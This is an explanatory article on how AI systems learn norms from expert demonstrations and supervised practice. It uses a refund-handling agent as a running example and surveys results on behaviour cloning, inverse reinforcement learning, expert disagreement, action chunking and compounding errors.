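# How AI systems learn norms from expert demonstration and graded autonomy

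## What learning norms by example and supervised practice involves

Learning norms from demonstration trains an AI system to behave acceptably in a role, using records of how competent people fill it. Researchers call the wider field imitation learning, learning from demonstration or apprenticeship learning. Its methods range from copying an expert's actions to inferring the goals and rules behind them. In supervised practice, the system does real work while a person can approve it, correct it or take over. Under graded autonomy, the people in charge give the system permission, in steps, to act without that review, and they can withdraw it.

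Many of the field's strongest results measure task success, such as whether a vehicle stays on the road. Task success is separate from whether a system follows the rules of its job. For example, a refund clerk who pays every claim can close each one in two minutes while breaking the shop's rules.

### The refund agent

A software agent might, for example, handle refund claims for an online shop. It reads a customer's message, looks up the order, and can then pay a refund, refuse, ask for more information or pass the claim to a manager. It may refund only what the shop's refund terms allow, must never reveal another customer's data, and must pass any claim above £200 to a manager.

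These rules differ in how fully they can be written down. A programmer can and should enforce the £200 limit in code. The privacy rule is short but takes some judgement to apply. If a woman asks whether the parcel her husband ordered has arrived, for example, a helpful answer discloses his order. The refund terms are harder still. They may cover "faulty" goods and exclude "normal wear", and an experienced clerk has learned from hundreds of photographs to tell a shoe heel that came unglued from one that wore out. If asked to state the rule, the clerk would probably give a few more examples.

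### Why examples carry what rules leave out

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." His example, which Autor (2014) quotes in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, was that schooling in the theory of the motorcar cannot replace a driver's skill. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) reproduces a passage in which Polanyi says that an art nobody can specify in detail passes only by example from master to apprentice, and that the apprentice picks up rules the master does not consciously know. The 2025 paper adds that people usually need this unwritten, or tacit, knowledge to apply written instructions to a messy case. In *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Gleave (2022) writes that learning an algorithm is often easier than writing it down, and that the same can be true of an objective.

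Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much of a shared judgement written criteria leave out. They gathered 2.8 million texts with 317 million recorded human judgements: which code changes maintainers merged, which papers conferences accepted, which stories readers upvoted. For each of 42 tasks, they built three predictors of those choices. The first used only checks that a program can run. The second added written criteria, which a language model applied to each text. The third was a model trained directly on the texts and the choices.

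Each predictor's score measures how well it ranked chosen texts above the rest, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means a perfect ranking. For short stories on Reddit, the written criteria scored 0.665 and the directly trained model scored 0.792. The criteria therefore accounted for (0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5), or about 57%, of the trained model's improvement over guessing. This share was at least 85% in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. The share that the written criteria missed tended to grow with the number of people behind each judgement (a correlation of 0.46 over 28 tasks), which may be relevant to norms because a norm belongs to a group.

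Spangher and colleagues claim to have ruled out several more mundane explanations for this remainder, such as too few criteria or too weak a judge, but they do not claim that it is tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense. Their data concern the merit of texts, not task success or obedience to a rule, so applying the percentages to a refund desk would be guesswork. Still, written criteria accounted for more than half of the predictable preference in every field, which suggests that a shop should write down what it can and use examples for the rest.

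### State, action, policy, reward and norm

A state is all the information the agent has at a given moment: the customer's message, the order record, the refund terms and the conversation so far. An action is something the agent can do next. A policy is the rule, usually a trained network, that the agent uses to choose an action in each state. It is written π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. (Policy here does not mean the shop's refund terms.) A demonstration is a record of the states an expert faced and the action the expert took in each, written as (s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂) and so on.

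A reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to each action in each state to represent what somebody wants. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions and shifts its policy towards those that bring a higher total reward over time. According to Arora and Doshi (2021), most methods for inferring rewards from behaviour assume a Markov decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action.

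Kelly, Westra and Setman (2025), in *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, define norms as social rules that set out what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for members of a community in different situations. They point out that these rules can influence behaviour even when nobody has written them down. For example, clerks who handle returns may all avoid joking about why a customer sent back a swimsuit, without any document telling them to.

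A goal, by contrast, is an outcome to bring about. The shop's goals are quick settlements and returning customers, and more of either is better. The privacy norm can't be traded off in this way, so pleasing ten customers does not justify disclosing an eleventh customer's address. A designer can try to express a norm as a reward by attaching a large penalty to each breach, and this often works. Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved that it cannot always work, because for some sets of acceptable behaviour, no Markov reward function makes exactly those behaviours the best ones.

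A small case shows why. Suppose the shop accepts either of two practices for goods that come back a day late: refund everyone or refuse everyone. It does not accept refunding Ann and refusing Ben. Let the reward for each decision depend only on the case in hand. If both acceptable practices are to reach the highest possible total, M, then

R(Ann, refund) + R(Ben, refund) = R(Ann, refuse) + R(Ben, refuse) = M.

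The two unequal treatments divide the same four numbers between them, so their totals sum to 2M. Neither total can exceed M, so each must equal M, and the unfair treatments earn as much reward as the fair ones. Adding what the agent decided for Ann to the state fixes this. Norms of consistency therefore need records that include past decisions.

A preference is what somebody would like. The customer would like the money and a soft-hearted clerk may like to pay it, but neither preference changes the refund terms. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* entry describes a view on which a norm survives because people hold conditional preferences, meaning that they prefer to conform provided that others do. The entry also presents the account of norms as mere patterns of behaviour as hard to defend, which is a problem for a learner that sees only behaviour. If the shift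 rota has clerks answer every claim before noon, the log shows a regularity as strong as the privacy rule, even though it comes only from scheduling.

The same distinction applies to the people who label training data. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that annotators who compare two answers from a language model are typically applying a standard such as harmlessness, rather than reporting what they would enjoy as users. The model learns an approximation of that standard from their choices.

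### A short history

The usual starting point is ALVINN, Dean Pomerleau's small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau (1989) trained it on 1,200 computer-generated road images, because collecting enough real ones was impractical, and it then drove a 400-metre wooded path at half a metre per second. Soon afterwards, in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau trained the network on about five minutes of human driving, with the camera image as input and the driver's steering as the correct output. It could then drive at up to 20 miles per hour. A driver who stays in the middle of the road never demonstrates how to get back there, so Pomerleau shifted and rotated each image to produce 14 more, with the steering adjusted to match. One network, trained on a faint dirt road with a ditch on the right, had mostly learned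 to follow the ditch, and it swerved from side to side when it drove the road in the opposite direction. All of these tests measured task success, in the form of road following.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, asked which reward function would make the observed behaviour optimal. Their main difficulty was that many reward functions fit any given behaviour. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a system can perform well without resolving this ambiguity. They assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, as a driver might weigh speed against distance from other cars. Their algorithm may never recover that reward, but it produces a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert when measured by it. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Training language models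 to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained the language model GPT-3 to reproduce good responses that contractors had written to instructions. The contractors also ranked answers from the model, and the team trained it further using a reward learned from those rankings.

Developers still commonly train language models with supervised fine-tuning, using example responses written by people or stronger models, and then with reinforcement learning. The reward may come from human comparisons, from a model that judges answers against written principles, or from automatic checks such as whether code passes its tests. Spangher and colleagues observe that developers now rely mainly on written principles, rubrics and checks. In their experiments, putting more weight on written criteria made a preference model lose some unwritten ones, but putting more weight on unwritten criteria did not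 make it lose written ones.

A person typically steers a robot's arm by remote control or guides it by hand while the system records camera images and joint movements. A network then learns to predict the next movements from the images. Many developers start with a network already trained on pictures and text.

### From the first recording to acting alone

To train the refund agent, the shop first picks clerks whose conduct it wants repeated and logs what they see and do. It makes sure the log includes unusual claims as well as routine ones about wrong sizes. The agent then learns to copy the clerks by training to predict their actions from what was on their screens. This is quite a cheap way to get an agent that handles ordinary claims much as the clerks do, but one mistake can lead it into a conversation unlike any the clerks had, where further mistakes are more likely.

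Correction supplies examples that the demonstrations lack. Suppose the agent has promised a customer a refund that the terms exclude. The good clerks never made such a promise, so their logs contain no example of backing out of one. To correct the agent, a clerk reviews the situations it got into, in simulation or on old claims, and provides the right action for each.

An agent that infers the goals and rules behind logged actions can apply them to cases unlike any in the log. Suppose every logged claim above £200 went to a manager, and the largest was £450. An agent that has inferred a limit will also send a £5,000 claim to a manager, but one that only copies actions may not. This inference can be wrong because several goals usually fit the same records. Explaining the reasons for a rule narrows the possible goals. For example, an agent that knows the privacy rule protects people from someone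 trying to find them has reason to refuse a caller who already knows the order number and asks only for the delivery address.

Examples and supervised practice will not cover some claims, such as a refund on a gift card from a closed branch. The agent then needs a mentor, a person or system it can ask for the right action while it is operating, and must recognise when to ask.

Before the agent deals with customers, the shop can test what it has learned. The useful tests are cases where the intended norm gives a different answer from other rules that fit the same examples. If all the large claims in the log came from business customers, the agent may have learned to send business customers, rather than large claims, to the manager. Testing it on a private customer's claim for £300 will show whether it did.

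During practice under review, the agent proposes actions on live claims and a reviewer approves, edits or blocks them. Real customers bring cases that no tester thought of, and every edit is a new example. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes storing these corrections and retrieving them for later cases, so that they guide the agent within hours, before anyone retrains the model. In the last step, the agent acts alone. The shop can allow this one skill at a time, perhaps starting with small refunds for damaged goods. This frees the reviewer's time, but the reviewer no longer supplies corrections, so somebody has to keep watching for errors by other means.

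Real projects skip or reorder these steps. The first ALVINN had no human driving to record. Many language models learn from written principles without inferring a reward from experts' behaviour. Weber and Taneja's design starts with observation, soon turns a professional's material into explicit guidance on method and style, and retrains the model late or never. In their pilot, with 40 to 60 prompts in each arm, that guidance raised the average quality score from 0.717 to 0.957. Another model gave the scores, and Weber and Taneja report no significance tests, so the figures only illustrate the mechanism. A firm that buys a capable general-purpose model might start by reviewing the model's work on live claims and learn from the edits which demonstrations it should have recorded.

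## Choosing the experts and the cases to record

A shop that wants to train a refund agent on its clerks' decisions has to choose which clerks to record. It can't rely on performance figures alone, because figures such as claims closed per hour measure task success and not whether a clerk follows the refund terms. Somebody who knows the terms should read a sample of a clerk's decisions before the shop treats that clerk as an expert. The shop also has to choose which claims to record, because cases that reveal a norm are rare in ordinary business.

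### When experts disagree

Suppose customers often return kettles that failed after eight months and have limescale inside. Half the clerks escalate these claims to a manager and half refuse them. A clone, meaning a policy trained to predict the experts' actions, learns the proportions. If p is the probability it gives to escalating, training minimises

−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = ½. The agent will then escalate one kettle and refuse the next at random, although every clerk was consistent. The developer can make the agent always take its most probable action, but then a 51 to 49 split among the clerks becomes a fixed rule that nobody decided on.

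Policies that output a number can average experts' conflicting choices. If half the clerks refund a £60 coat in full and half refund nothing, a policy trained to minimise its squared error will offer £30, which no clerk would. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of a cup that people grasp by the handle or by the rim, where the average of the two grasps may miss both. On one insertion task with a tolerance of 1 mm, a method that can represent several strategies succeeded 83.3% of the time, compared with 6.7% for squared-error regression.

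*Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested a policy that averages the experts' actions on four simulated navigation tasks with 2 to 16 valid routes. The policy failed every time. It also scored 0% on a real surgical robot when trained on demonstrations of two ways of grasping tissue, while another policy, which used only one of the two ways, succeeded 85% of the time. But averaging remained competitive on five standard simulation benchmarks, where the experts nearly always acted much the same way in similar situations, so a developer who relies on those benchmarks could easily miss the problem.

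Some methods keep the alternatives separate. *Behavior Transformers* (2022) sorts the recorded actions into groups, predicts a group, and then adjusts the action within it. In a driving simulator, the resulting policy learned to turn both left and right at a junction, as the demonstrators had. A developer wants this when both turns are fine, but for the kettles it would only reproduce the clerks' disagreement more faithfully.

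The shop should therefore look for disagreements before training, for example by giving every clerk the same fifty old claims. Sometimes the clerks who escalate know something that is missing from the record, such as what the customer said on the phone, and the shop can add it. If they simply read the terms differently, a manager has to choose a reading, and the shop should relabel or drop the records that conflict with it. The same check is worth making before merging logs from two branches. In *ABC* (2022), cloning earned no meaningful reward when trained on pooled demonstrations that aimed at two different targets.

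### What good conduct leaves out

Even clerks who agree perfectly may leave little evidence of what they would refuse to do. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, describe a robot that watches a person walk to a goal and has to infer whether people may walk on the grass. Suppose the robot starts at even odds and the routes over grass and pavement are equally good. If the grass is allowed, the person takes the pavement half the time, and if it is forbidden, always. After one walk on the pavement, the probability that the grass is forbidden is

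(½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × ½) = 2/3.

After ten such walks, the probability that the grass is forbidden is above 99.9%, but only if the grass is a useful route. If it leads nowhere the person wants to go, they will stay on the pavement whether or not the grass is forbidden, so even a thousand walks will not change the probability.

For most of a refund clerk's day, breaking a rule would not be useful. If no stranger ever asks for a customer's address, the log will look the same whether or not the clerk would have refused. Any method for inferring prohibitions from conduct needs some occasions on which breaking the rule would have been useful.

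The shop can create these occasions by having a colleague pose as a husband asking about his wife's order, or plead for an exception on a claim the terms exclude. These near-violation cases work best in pairs that differ in one fact, such as a claim for £195 and the same claim for £205, because the change in the clerk's answer then shows which fact mattered. The permitted half of each pair also matters because the agent may learn to refuse genuine customers if most of the recorded requests for an address come from impostors.

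Some experimental evidence supports choosing cases this way. In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022), an artificial teacher avoided demonstrations that fitted more than one goal. Its learners could then tell apart two goals that an ordinary teacher's demonstrations had left ambiguous. Learners that also assumed the teacher was avoiding ambiguity reached a perfect score twice as fast as ordinary learners with an ordinary teacher. The experiment measured whether learners could identify and reach goals, so it doesn't show that they learned a norm.

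Counterexamples are records of wrong actions, labeled as wrong. A model trained only to imitate would copy them, so the training method has to use the labels, for instance by teaching the model to prefer the corrected reply to the faulty one. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) found that people remembered a robot's policy better over time after correcting faulty demonstrations of it and explaining their predictions aloud. Because the learners were people, this is only weak evidence about training a model.

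### Doing a task and showing it

A clerk who knows a trainee is watching may work differently, perhaps opening the order record to check a name she already remembers. In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues measured this difference in two experiments with sixty online participants each.

In the first experiment, participants moved across a grid to one of three possible goals. The researchers told the "Do" group that their bonus depended on the goals they reached. They told the "Show" group that a partner who did not know the goal would see their moves, and that their bonus depended on how well that partner did at the task. Several routes were equally short, but some made the goal clear earlier. For the two goals where routes differed in this way, Show participants took a clearer route on an average of 1.82 of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for Do participants.

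The second experiment is closer to teaching a rule. The grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each colour was either safe or carried a two-point penalty. White tiles were always safe. All participants knew which colours were safe, and the Show group also knew that another person would watch them and then apply the lesson on a different grid. The Do group took efficient routes. The Show group went out of their way to cross several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and walked back and forth between safe tiles. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, against 0.10 for the Do group, yet earned about as many points. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which infers a reward function from behaviour, recovered the tiles' true values more accurately from the Show routes than from the Do routes.

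This is a good reason to ask clerks to show the work. But Ho and colleagues tested an algorithm that infers rewards, and an agent that copies actions would also learn to walk back and forth. For that kind of agent, clerks should teach by choosing revealing cases and performing checks the agent should also perform.

Milli and Dragan show that it is riskier for a learner to assume it is being taught than to take behaviour at face value. When people are merely doing the task, the face-value learner does at least as well as any other, because its assumption is correct. If those people start teaching with that learner in mind, its results improve or stay the same. So a face-value learner with a teacher never does worse than a learner that wrongly assumes it is being taught.

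Their proof assumes that teaching helps the face-value learner, so they also tested both learners on the data from the tile experiment. The face-value learner inferred the rewards slightly more accurately even from the Show group, though the difference was not statistically significant. One partial explanation is that people teach unevenly, since the model of teaching was the better fit for only 70% of the people in that group. It is safer to ask clerks to teach but have the algorithm treat their records as ordinary work.

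A clerk could also explain the case in words. In a teaching game between people, *Show or Tell?* found that demonstrations were less likely than language to convey nuance, but that language lost more of its effectiveness when teacher and learner perceived things differently. If the clerk inspects a shoe by hand and the agent gets only one small photograph, "the glue has gone yellow" may mean little to it.

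### Recovery cases and action chunking

Good demonstrations lack recovery cases, which can have severe consequences in continuous control, where actions are quantities such as forces or positions. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) starts from an earlier proof about ordinary cloning. For some systems, when a policy with squared error ε on the expert's own data acts alone for T steps, its squared departure from the expert's path grows at least in proportion to Cᵀε, where C is greater than 1. If C were 1.1, a hundred steps would multiply the squared error by nearly 14,000.

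Zhang and colleagues analyse two remedies. The first is action chunking, in which the policy observes the situation, takes several actions, and then observes again. A slightly wrong policy that reacts at every step can keep amplifying its own errors. If it doesn't react during a chunk, a system that naturally settles after a disturbance has time to damp those errors. Under the theorem's assumptions, E is at most a constant times ε, however long the task lasts. The chunks can be fairly short, since the required length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system.

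The theorem mainly assumes that the system is stable without feedback, meaning that two runs given the same actions from slightly different starting points must converge. A robot arm whose built-in controller tracks commanded positions usually satisfies this. The theorem also assumes that the policy does not change abruptly between similar states, and that it would be stable on the dynamics it has implicitly learned. In a simulated task of hanging up a tool, executing slightly longer chunks greatly increased the success rate, while predicting more actions but executing only the first did not. In a simulated running robot, which lacks the required stability, chunking severely reduced performance.

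The second remedy, exploratory data collection, can handle such unstable systems. The researchers add random noise to the expert's actions as the machine carries them out, which pushes the machine slightly off course. They record the action the expert intended in each resulting state, so the learner sees how to recover but isn't trained to copy the noise. With noise of size σ on half of the recorded runs, E is at most a constant times Tε/σ², where ε now includes the error on the noisy runs. This bound grows linearly with T instead of exponentially. It requires an expert who reliably recovers from small disturbances, smooth dynamics and policies, and noise that is not too large.

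One round of this data worked about as well on the running robot as methods that return to the expert repeatedly. Recording the noisy actions instead of the intended ones ruined the result. All of these tests measured task performance, and the experts were trained neural networks in simulation, where falls can't injure anyone. Zhang and colleagues warn that random noise may be unsuitable for highly dexterous robots.

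The theorems do not cover a refund agent, which chooses words and discrete actions, but the recording trick still applies. The shop can give a clerk a conversation in which somebody has already promised an excluded refund, and ask the clerk to continue it. The agent should train on the clerk's reply, with the false promise only as context.

### Mixed quality, and quality against quantity

Additional recordings help less when they all come from similar situations. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) drew three training sets of equal size from a collection of over a million robot recordings. One covered few settings, another contained the tasks most relevant to the tests, and the last sampled every task. After further training on four household jobs, such as pouring water, the robots scored on average 0.33, 0.36 and 0.46 out of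 1, respectively. The last set produced the best scores even though fewer of its recordings contained the skills needed for the tests (59%, against 71% for the set of relevant tasks).

Variety among the demonstrators was less useful. Operators moved at different speeds, so the same camera image could precede different movements. Shi and colleagues trained a small model to predict the typical speed in each situation, then stretched or compressed the recordings to match, without changing the different paths the operators took. On two tasks, training on 60 adjusted demonstrations worked better than training on 120 unadjusted ones.

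These scores measure task success, but averaging the experts' behavior could distort a norm. If half the drivers in a group slow to 20 miles per hour outside a school and half continue at 40, the average speed is 30. The developer should find out which drivers were right before averaging them.

When some recordings are plainly better than others, the developer can discard or down-weight the worst. Another option is to learn from ranked demonstrations. A manager might put several handlings of the same claim in order, without having to say how much better each one is. The developer then fits a reward function so that the total rewards A and B of two handlings predict which the manager preferred:

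P(A preferred to B) = eᴬ / (eᴬ + eᴮ).

If two handlings have totals of 2 and 1, for example, the first has a 73% chance of being preferred. Ouyang and colleagues used rankings of a language model's answers in a similar way. A policy trained on the fitted reward can, in principle, do better work than any of the demonstrations, because the reward extends the trend from worse to better handlings. The reward can also extend the wrong trend, so if the better handlings happened to be shorter, the agent may become curt.

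Improving the demonstrators may be cheaper. In *Training People to Reward Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) used an algorithm to guide novices who were teaching a robot a movement with only eight demonstrations. The guidance improved the robot's learning by 89% on that skill and 70% on skills the novices had not practised teaching.

### Demonstrations by people and by models

A clerk's demonstrations can show judgement that nobody has written down, but 3,000 replies at four minutes each would take 200 hours of clerks' time, and staging the rare cases would add to that. The demonstrations will also reflect the clerks' disagreements and the times when they work badly.

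A language model could write the same 3,000 replies far faster and in a uniform style, including replies to situations the shop has never faced. But its only information about the shop's practice would be its instructions and any examples it gets. It may fill the unwritten part with generic customer service, which the agent will copy. It is also likely to repeat its errors, whereas different clerks tend to make different ones. If the model applies "normal wear" wrongly, it may do so in every shoe claim, and the agent will then learn the error as a rule. Much of the work therefore moves from writing to checking. At one minute each, checking every reply would take 50 hours. Checking a tenth of them would take five, and would probably catch a repeated error but miss many isolated ones.

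Robotics developers also generate demonstrations by machine, but their reasons for keeping those demonstrations uniform do not transfer well to norms. *One-Shot Real-World Demonstration Synthesis for Scalable Bimanual Manipulation* (2025) varies the surroundings in its synthetic demonstrations but not the order of the steps, because varying the order did not raise success rates in preliminary tests. The method is based on the principle that success depends mainly on achieving the correct interactions, not on how the robot carries them out. For a norm, how the system acts often matters. Two replies may both correctly refuse the husband's request, but one may first confirm that his wife has placed an order.

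A shop with limited clerk time could have a model write varied customer messages and draft the routine replies, while clerks decide the doubtful claims and the near-violations.

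## Copying the expert's actions

The simplest way for the shop to use its recordings is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to predict what the clerk did in each recorded situation. Training requires only the log, so the agent meets no customers and nobody has to score its conduct. Problems arise after training, when the agent's own actions begin to determine which situations it faces.

### From a log to a running agent

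Suppose the log holds 3,000 conversations of 20 steps each. The developer turns each step into a pair (s, a) of the state and the clerk's action, which makes 60,000 pairs. The developer should set aside a few hundred whole conversations for checking, because steps from the same conversation are too alike to test each other fairly.

The usual training loss for a pair is the log loss, −log π(a | s), which is small when the policy gives the clerk's action a high probability. If the clerk asked for a photograph and the policy gave that action a probability of 90%, the loss is 0.11. If the policy gave it 10%, the loss is 2.30. For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, developers often use squared error instead.

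The training algorithm adds up the loss on a small batch of pairs, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeats this with further batches. The developer stops training when the loss on the conversations set aside no longer falls. In the rollout that follows, the policy reads the state, picks an action, and receives a new state that includes that action and the customer's response.

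Supervised fine-tuning of a language model is the same procedure applied to tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The state is the prompt plus the reply so far, the action is the next token, and the loss is again the log loss. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) points out that even the first stage of a language model's training, on general text, fits this description. During fine-tuning, the model predicts each token from a partial reply written by the clerk, but during a rollout it has to continue its own text. If it has just written "Yes, your wife's order" to the husband, it must continue from a phrase that no careful clerk would have used.

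### How one error leads to more

Suppose a conversation has 20 steps, and at each step the agent has a 1% chance of departing from what the clerk would do. The probability of no departures is 0.99²⁰, or 81.8%, so 18.2% of conversations contain at least one.

The cost depends on what happens next. If the agent recovers at once, the average conversation has 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 wrong steps. If it never recovers, step t is off course whenever a departure has happened by then, which has probability 1 − 0.99ᵗ. The average number of steps off course is then

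(1 − 0.99) + (1 − 0.99²) + … + (1 − 0.99²⁰) ≈ 2.0.

The error rate is the same in both cases, but the cost is ten times as high.

For a small error rate ε, each term 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ is close to tε. Over H steps (researchers call H the horizon), the sum is therefore close to

ε(1 + 2 + … + H) = εH(H + 1)/2,

which grows with the square of H. A longer task has more steps at which the first error can happen, and more steps left for that error to spoil. At 40 steps, the agent that never recovers spends 7.2 steps off course, while the one that recovers at once spends 0.4. The growth has to flatten eventually, since a run can't have more than H bad steps.

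The underlying problem is covariate shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the agent meets when it acts. The agent's 1% error rate applies only to situations the clerks encountered, and its error rate in other situations could be anything.

Ross and Bagnell (2010) turned this argument into a theorem in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Suppose a policy runs for H steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of steps in situations the expert encounters. Its total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most H²ε. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example close to text generation in which the cost does grow this way. The model has an error rate of ε when it sees the correct previous output, but in use it sees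 its own. With ε at 1% and 20 outputs, the paper's formula gives about 1.9 mistakes, compared with 0.2 if the model always saw the correct previous output.

They also prove a better bound for a policy whose error rate is ε in the situations it reaches itself. Its excess cost is at most uHε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Asking for the same photograph twice adds little, because a good clerk would apologise and carry on, but promising an excluded refund adds more. If u stays small, the excess cost grows only in proportion to H, but the developer has to reduce the error rate in the situations the agent itself reaches, which is the purpose of DAgger, their correction method.

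Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) proved in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* that no algorithm can avoid a shortfall that grows with H² without further assumptions, even if the learner may query the expert during training. For any algorithm, there is a task on which its expected shortfall is at least proportional to |S|H²/N, up to a maximum proportional to H, where |S| is the number of possible states and N is the number of demonstrations.

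In the constructed task, the expert's action always leads to a new state drawn at random, and any other action leads to a dead end with no reward for the rest of the run. Nearly all the states are rare, each with a probability of 1/(N + 1), so N demonstrations have roughly a 37% chance of missing a particular one at any given step. The expert may also follow a different rule at every step, so an example from step 3 does not help at step 7.

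Querying doesn't help because the learner can only ask about the state it is in. It collects the same data as demonstrations if it follows the expert's answers, and ignoring an answer puts it in the dead end, where it can learn nothing useful. Plain cloning matches this limit, up to a constant factor, when the expert always acts the same way in the same state. Knowing exactly how each action changes the state does help, and Rajaraman and colleagues give an algorithm that uses this knowledge and whose shortfall grows with H to the power of 1.5.

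### When a longer task is no harder to learn

Most real policies do not learn a separate rule for every step. A language model uses the same weights for its first token and its hundredth, so a lesson from one step carries over to others. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed how much this changes. They assume that the expert always takes the same action in a given state, that the set of policies Π available to the learner includes the expert's, and that the total reward for a run lies between 0 and R. With probability at least 1 − δ, cloning with log loss on n demonstrations then falls short of the expert by at most

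8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where |Π| is the number of available policies.

This bound does not include H, so if R and |Π| stay the same as the task gets longer, a thousand-step task needs no more demonstrations than a ten-step one. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, then R = H and the shortfall grows in proportion to H. If the policy also has a separate rule for each step, log |Π| grows in proportion to H too. The shortfall then grows in proportion to H², as in the result of Rajaraman and colleagues, so the two results are compatible.

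The proof counts the runs in which the clone departs from the expert, instead of counting individual steps. An average error of 1% per step over 20-step conversations could mean that the clone is wrong at one step in 20% of conversations, or at every step in 1% of them. The quadratic bound has to allow for the first case, which spoils twenty times as many conversations. But the log losses of the steps add up to the log loss of the whole conversation, so n demonstrations limit the share of conversations with any departure, however long each one is. A clone with a fixed 1% error per step would still depart in 18.2% of 20-step conversations, but under these assumptions the error per step should fall as the demonstrations get longer.

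The share of runs with a departure is also the same whether the clone replays the expert's runs or acts for itself, since the two are identical until the first departure. The shop can therefore replay the conversations it set aside and count those in which the agent would have made at least one different decision. If the clerks are consistent and new customers resemble the recorded ones, this gives a rough estimate of how many live conversations will contain a departure.

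To test the theory, Foster and colleagues trained neural networks as experts and cloned them with networks of the same design, so that the learner could represent the expert. They scaled the rewards to keep the total the same for longer runs. In a simulated walking task and the Atari game BeamRider, the clones' shortfall did not grow significantly as runs got longer. It did grow when the task was closing a string of brackets in the right order, where a longer string requires a more complex expert. These experiments measured task success, and none tested whether a clone obeyed a prohibition.

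A refund desk may not satisfy the assumptions either. When clerks disagree about kettles with limescale, the same state can lead to different actions. In the worst case, the shortfall then shrinks with 1/√n instead of 1/n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. If every step also earns a reward, the number of demonstrations needed grows with H² again. And if a clerk relied on a phone call that is missing from the record, no available policy can match the clerk, and the resulting shortfall can grow with the horizon. Foster and colleagues expect live access to the expert to help in practice, by an amount that depends on the problem.

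### Steering angles and other continuous actions

The bounds so far assume that the clone can choose exactly the expert's action most of the time. A refund agent can, because it either escalates a claim or doesn't. A robot that should turn its wrist by 31.4 degrees will never turn it by exactly that amount. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, give a simple case in which a learner estimates a smooth function from n exact samples. The learner's typical error can be as small as 1/n, but it has no chance of getting the exact value at a new point. If any difference counts as a departure, every run departs at the first step, so counting the runs that depart is useless. We need to measure instead how large the departures are and whether they shrink or grow.

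Copying errors can grow exponentially even in a system where disturbances die out exponentially fast, both when the system is left alone and when the expert controls it. Simchowitz and colleagues prove this for a smooth, non-random expert and any algorithm that learns only from recordings and produces a similarly simple policy. For any such algorithm, there is a system in which the error in operation exceeds the error on the expert's data by a factor proportional to at least 1.05ᴴ, up to a ceiling, where H is the number of steps. The value of 1.05ᴴ is 2.7 at 20 steps, 132 at 100 and over 17,000 at 200.

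The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. The learner cannot tell from the recordings which system it has. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate either expert. Any simple policy that imitates the recorded actions well will make one of the two systems unstable, so small errors in that system keep growing. The result also applies to methods that infer a reward from the recordings, as long as they do not interact with the system and their final policy is simple.

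In a simulation of such a system, a clone trained with squared error drifted further and further from the expert's path. Doing nothing and acting at random produced larger errors at first, but those errors did not accumulate, and both did better in the end than every learned policy.

The theorem does not always apply to more complex policies, such as a diffusion policy, which starts from random noise and refines it into an action, or a policy that uses action chunking. In the simulation, the diffusion policy did better than the ordinary clone, and chunking improved it further. Recordings that spread widely enough around the expert's usual path also limit the growth, which is a reason to collect exploratory data.

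*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) compares chunking with a delayed policy, which chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an earlier state. Both reduce compounding by the same amount, so chunking does not seem to work merely by cutting the number of decisions. The paper's theorem covers smooth systems in general, including ones without the stability that Zhang and colleagues assumed. In this broader class, chunking slows the exponential growth of error but does not stop it. Over H steps, an ordinary clone's error can grow like 2ᴴ, compared with (k + 1)^(H/k) for chunks of k actions. For 20 steps and chunks of four, that is about 1,000,000 for the ordinary clone and 3,125 with chunking.

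A developer can also sort continuous actions into bins, so that a network can predict them like tokens. Rounding an action to its bin adds error. Cao and Xie prove that the effect of this error grows no faster than a fixed power of the horizon H if the system is stable and the policy's probabilities change gradually between similar states. Simple bins suit this last condition better than learned groupings of actions, which can be accurate on the expert's data and still violate it.

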